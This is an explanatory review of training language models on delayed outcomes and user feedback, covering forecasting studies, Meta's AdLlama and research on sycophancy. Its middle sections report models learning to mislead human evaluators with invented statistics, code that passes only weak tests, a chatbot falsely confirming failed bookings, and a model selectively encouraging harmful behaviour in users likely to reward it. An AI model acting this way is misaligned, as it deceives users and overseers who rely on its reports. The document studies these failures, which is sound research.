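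In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), two models with 14 billion parameters produced their own forecasts, and a program ranked the forecasts by how close they came to what later happened. Training on the rankings improved accuracy by 7% to 10%. The models also beat versions trained on randomly assigned outcomes by a similar margin, so the gain came from the real outcomes and not just from extra training.

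Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, instead used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. The penalty was again the Brier score, or squared error, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 1,265 later questions, the score fell from 0.215 to 0.190 when the researchers combined seven forecasts from the trained model. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

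The researchers had to change the training method to get this result. As in the abstention experiments of He and colleagues, the problem was GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It made the model overconfident, with 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without the division. The researchers also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeated training let it memorise the outcomes.

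A later experiment allows a direct comparison between feedback and scale. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about events between July 2024 and early 2025, then tested it on 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

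| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Before training, the smaller model was hardly better than someone who always says 50%. Using seven times as many forecasts helped a little and using seven times as many parameters helped more, but training on outcomes helped most. The comparison doesn't show that scale is useless, since the researchers didn't train the larger model on outcomes. It also tests judgement about future events, not recall of obscure facts. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news to decide what had happened, so some recorded outcomes may be wrong.

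Both experiments used events that were already over. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that waits for the outcomes. Every evening at 20:00, it collects 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model searches the web and gives a probability for each question, and the system saves the whole process. At 20:30 the next day, a program looks up the outcomes, adds the rewards to the saved records and updates the model. Over eight days, three models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

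Even with a one-day delay, an average of 36% of questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled check. The system discarded these questions, although many of their outcomes might have appeared later. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, October 2026) also trained a model to do its own searches, using more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. The model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the running cost. That is impressive for a cheap model, but both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so the result isn't strong evidence of forecasting skill.

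### When the answer affects the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, advice is meant to change what happens, which makes credit assignment (working out which answer caused an outcome) much harder. Suppose 70% of patients recover after one piece of advice and 75% after another. A single recovery is almost no evidence of which advice is better. To detect the difference reliably, a developer would have to assign the advice at random to about 1,250 people in each group, which could be unethical for serious illnesses.

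A simulation can remove the other causes because, unlike a patient, it can be returned to an earlier state and run again. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses simulated small businesses that a program can restore to a chosen morning. It then runs four continuations with the same history and the same future random events, so any difference in the results comes from the agent's decisions.

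Whether a verdict remains useful after the model has changed also depends on whether the model's answer affected the outcome. If the tax office rejects a deduction, its decision settles the question, so the developer can put the same question to a newer model and grade the new answer, as long as the law is the same. But a patient's recovery doesn't show what would have happened after different advice, so it is evidence only about the answer the patient received.

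Training a new model on an old answer works only if the new model is similar to the one that wrote it. Methods such as GRPO correct for small changes between updates by dividing each token's current probability by its probability under the old model. They typically cap the increase at 20%, so a reward has no further effect once the token has become more than 20% more likely. After several months, however, the current model may hardly ever write the old answer.

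One option is to leave the model's weights unchanged and store lessons in a separate memory, as the agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) do. After a failed task, the agent receives the correct sequence of actions, much as a support worker might see how a colleague resolved a ticket. Because these corrections are verified, the experiment tests whether an agent can learn from late feedback, not whether real feedback is reliable.

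### What companies already do

Meta has deployed a language model trained on clicks, though clicks are not what advertisers ultimately want. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained AdLlama, which rewrites ads, on historical click rates. They compared ads with the same image and target audience but different text, which rules out many other causes of differences in click rates. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had a model trained only by imitation. Purchases would have been a better measure, but they were too rare to give a clear signal.

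*SalesLoop* (2026) learns from sales how to rank potential customers for sales staff. In a 160-day test, it raised the number of sales by 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in another. But ranking customers is a much narrower task than answering questions, and a sale is easy to record.

No developer appears to have publicly described a general-purpose assistant that is trained on whether its answers turned out to be right days or weeks later, though companies may be doing this privately. Of the published systems that train language models, FutureWorld comes closest, but it is a research project and its questions are about public events.

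### What a usable record would contain

To learn from late outcomes, a developer has to start keeping records when the model answers. A record for the tax question might look like this:

| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and model version | "Yes, you can deduct your home office" | Shows what the user was actually told |
| Stated confidence | 80% | Makes it possible to measure calibration |
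| Date of the next check | 1 September | Separates "too early to tell" from "no reply" |
| Action taken | The user claimed the deduction | Shows whether the answer could have affected the outcome |
| Outcome and source | The tax office rejected the claim by letter | Provides the label |
| Consent | The user allows a follow-up and use in training | Makes the use of personal data legitimate |
| Link | A random code shared by all the entries | Connects the outcome to the answer without a name |

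FutureWorld already stores the question, the time, the searches, the probability, the scheduled check and the outcome. It doesn't need users' consent because its questions are about public events. But tax and health records are private, and a user who agrees to a follow-up may want to withdraw within six months.

The check date also lets a developer ask a random sample of users what happened instead of waiting for complaints. This would reduce the problem of silence, but not everyone would reply. Suppose again that 10% of answers are wrong. If 80% of the users with a wrong answer replied and only 40% of the others did, the error rate among the replies would be 18%.

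## Do users reward what is true or what pleases them?

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so many of them can't tell a false answer from a true one. Suppose, for illustration, that users recognise one wrong answer in five and approve of every other answer. A model that guesses and is right 10% of the time then gets approval for those answers and for four-fifths of the rest, or 82% of its guesses. An honest "I don't know" would have to please more than 82% of users to earn a better average rating.

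### Approval can rise while accuracy stays flat

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. They used two models with 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to judge each argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

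The reward for the reading task came from a model trained on either human ratings of similar arguments or votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two simplest available tests, because the students' own tests were mostly simple. The last two columns show how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

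| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but more convincingly after. In one answer about academic publishing, it supported the wrong choice with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the students' own tests but failed more thorough ones.

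When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The models are small and old, and the time limits made it harder for evaluators to check answers. But the evaluators had the relevant passage and a financial incentive to be careful, and many chatbot users have neither.

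### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because several changes came at once, outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

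User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and followed the users' judgement. A trial that measures what users like is unlikely to show that a model has learned to please them too much.

OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could reduce flattery that people grow tired of, but it would do little about a wrong birthday that a user never discovers, because the user stays satisfied.

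### Models can learn which users to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from user ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model that played the users. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket but its booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the tool and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned an error. After training, the chatbot often falsely confirmed the booking.

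In another setting, people told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise that 2% from their background descriptions. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

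Filtering the training data helped in some settings. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This stopped the false booking confirmations, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers wrote the users' preferences into the simulation, so the results don't show how many real people would reward such behaviour.

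*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real conversations with Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's view of reality received a thumbs-up more often than average. In most of them, Claude validated what the user already believed, and it rarely invented things outright. In a very small number of cases, users acted on what Claude had told them. Those who sent messages it had drafted often regretted it at once, and many of the messages damaged relationships. Most of those who adopted a conspiracy theory with Claude's encouragement went on believing it, and users who still believe a false answer have no reason to rate it badly.

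### How strong is the preference for agreement?

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions. They told the model to put accuracy before agreement in one, told it to be agreeable in two, more strongly in one than the other, and added no instruction in the fourth. They then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. After the challenges, the model was right on 81.9% of questions when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no added instruction, and 8.7% under the stronger instruction to be agreeable.

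Two hundred people also discussed topics such as the four-day week, each with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the version that put accuracy first 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Ratings for the most agreeable version did not differ significantly from those for the ordinary one.

A developer who chose among these versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one. But these results don't show that people prefer false answers, because the discussions were about opinions, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test. The instructions may also have changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed.

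Researchers at Meta found a weaker preference in existing data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large collections of people's comparisons of chatbot answers. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with a claim the user had made. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

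| Claim by the user | HH-RLHF (paid workers) | Chatbot Arena (real users) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest on average, and some of it is appropriate because users are often right. But the largest figure in the table is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, whose voters most resemble ordinary chatbot users. The contrast with Community Alignment suggests that the preference depends on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

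### Ratings that measure something else

Some user ratings give a developer almost no information about quality. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers gave to Spanish translations of product titles. Half of the titles had five stars. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (ρ = −0.05). For example, shoppers gave the title of a packet of bean seeds one star, while the experts gave it 4.66. The shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase. The titles were also hard to rate, since the experts agreed only slightly with one another.

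Clicks worked better as feedback. When a shopper searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated product title, Kreutzer and colleagues measured how many of the title's words appeared in the search. Training on this signal improved the translations. The shoppers wanted to find a particular product, so they had a reason to choose carefully, and nobody had asked them to judge a translation.

Written complaints contain more information than star ratings, but training on them doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues got mixed results with both Vicuna and Mistral-7B. On the short questions of MT-Bench, Mistral-7B scored 6.32 after training on answers rewritten to address complaints, and 5.77 after training on new answers to the same requests that ignored the complaints. On the longer questions of WildBench, it scored 31.8 with the rewritten answers and 51.7 with the new ones. One possible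 reason is that training on complaints teaches a model to look for unstated wishes, while the longer questions already state clearly what the user wants.

### What users notice and model judges miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) explain such results differently in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that the language models that usually score answers in these experiments overlook the improvements.

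The researchers took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and planted errors in them. For example, they removed the condition from a database command that should delete only inactive users, so it would delete everyone. Two models then revised each faulty answer, once with a simulated user's explanation of how to fix it and once without. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 real complaints, leaving out matters of personal taste.

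The last column shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the judge, preferred the revision with feedback when only that revision fixed the problem.

| Errors | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
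| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge did worst on problems that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix by itself. A model that can't detect an error is probably also bad at recognising a correction. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more often, and the judge tended to reward such changes.

Even vague feedback helped. In a smaller test with planted errors, Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of them without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it.

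This is good evidence that accurate feedback can improve an answer in ways a model judge misses. It is weaker evidence of how accurate real users are. The model that planted the errors also wrote the simulated feedback, so the feedback always identified a real error. For the real complaints, "fixed" means that another model classified the new answer as addressing the complaint, and its classifications agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (κ = 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). If a user wrongly insisted on a date, changing the answer to that date would count as a fix. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised individual answers without training a model on them.

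### Learning from users every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports that small errors in reading feedback add up over time. Kongsilp ran 127 simulations of a small language model that worked during the day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In most of them, a 0.6-billion-parameter model shopped in an online store on behalf of simulated users. A regular exam scored the model from 0 to 100.

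When the judge had the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own purchases after receiving the user's comments peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to score the user's reaction without seeing the result. One version mistook polite thanks for approval. When the shopping model had bought nothing and the user answered, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!", this version gave the reply the top score. In three of five simulations, the shopping model learned from such thanks on the first night, and its scores fell to between 0 and 3.

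A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of five simulations scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most a tenth of their lessons came from failed attempts. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge had access to the true outcome, but Kongsilp hasn't established whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline.

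In a customer-service test, reading reactions correctly was not enough, because customers couldn't see the database where the model changed their bookings and orders. They sincerely thanked the model for tasks it had failed, and these failures made up 80% of the examples it learned from. Over 30 days, training on reactions lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so false praise can't be the only cause. The gap was wider on airline bookings, where the final success rate was 2% after training on reactions and 35% after training on true outcomes.

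These experiments used very small models and simulated users, and in the shop the models mainly learned to complete a purchase. Larger models may be less fragile, but even a model that interprets users' reactions well can't extract information the users never had.

### When a reaction is evidence of truth

Approval is evidence that an answer is right only if users approve of right answers more often than wrong ones. By Bayes' rule:

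odds of being right after approval = odds before × P(approval | right) / P(approval | wrong)

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are right, so the odds are 4 to 1. The approval rates below are invented.

| User | Approves if right | Approves if wrong | Chance that an approved answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer who has run the code | 90% | 10% | 97% |
| Someone reading about an obscure scientist | 90% | 85% | 81% |

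When a programmer approves code after running it, little doubt remains that it works, whereas a reader's approval is almost no evidence that an answer is true. A developer can therefore learn more from feedback on code, recipes and repair instructions, which people can try out, than from feedback on history or law. Even the programmer's approval is much weaker evidence before the code has run. This is also why ratings changed when Liang and colleagues showed raters simulated consequences.

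Users are also more likely to reward a correct answer when they need the result. The eBay shoppers needed to find a product, and a programmer needs working code. Users are less likely to reward a correct answer when they want to be told they are right. Someone who asks whether they or their partner started an argument may reward the answer that takes their side.

Users also need to report both failures and successes. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions about code and 10,000 about history, and 10% of its answers in each subject are wrong. Users notice 90% of the errors in code but only 10% of those in history. They complain about 10% of the errors they notice and give a thumbs-up to 2% of the remaining answers, including the errors they miss. The developer receives 90 complaints and 182 thumbs-up about code, and 10 complaints and 198 thumbs-up about history. Complaints make up 33% of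 the ratings for code and 5% for history, although the chatbot is equally reliable in both. Training on these ratings would do less to discourage errors in history, where users are less able to notice them.

### Biased samples and false ratings

The few people who respond may also differ from those who don't, perhaps by being more expert, more annoyed or fonder of the chatbot. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias. Surveying a random sample of users helps, as it does with late outcomes, and the survey should include "I can't tell" as an option.

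Low response rates also make manipulation easier. If users rate one message in a thousand, 100,000 messages about a company's product produce about 100 honest ratings. Ten people can match that number by submitting ten false ratings each. Kreutzer and colleagues couldn't rule out malicious ratings on eBay, and Williams and colleagues list deliberate steering among the reasons user feedback is unreliable. Limits on ratings per account make this harder but don't stop someone with many accounts.

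The random checks that reveal errors among answers that got no feedback can also measure these problems if they include answers that got a thumbs-up or a complaint. They show how often users in each subject approve of right answers and of wrong ones, the two rates needed for Bayes' rule. Where the two rates are nearly equal, the developer can use the ratings for tone and ignore them for accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data in a similar way, then reweighting it so that it doesn't reward agreement where a correction is needed.

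The same checks can show which users are reliable. If users make independent errors, and one of them has been right about a share p of checked answers, the best weight for that person's vote on whether an answer is right is:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A user who is right half the time gets a weight of 0. The weight is 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%, so one user who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. A user who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. But most people rate too few answers for a developer to estimate how often they are right, and a good record in programming is weak evidence of reliability in medicine. An attacker could also build up a good record with honest ratings before submitting false ones.

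A complaint is often more useful as a reason to check an answer than as a label for training. If a quick search contradicts the user, the developer can discard the complaint, and if it supports the user, the developer has a corrected answer and a source. Suppose half of the complaints about facts are justified and 10% of all answers are wrong. Checking 100 complaints would reveal about 50 errors, while checking 100 random answers would reveal about 10. Random checks are still necessary because some false beliefs are widespread. If most users think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a chatbot that correctly denies it will get complaints even from people with excellent records of accurate complaints, and one that repeats the myth will get almost none.
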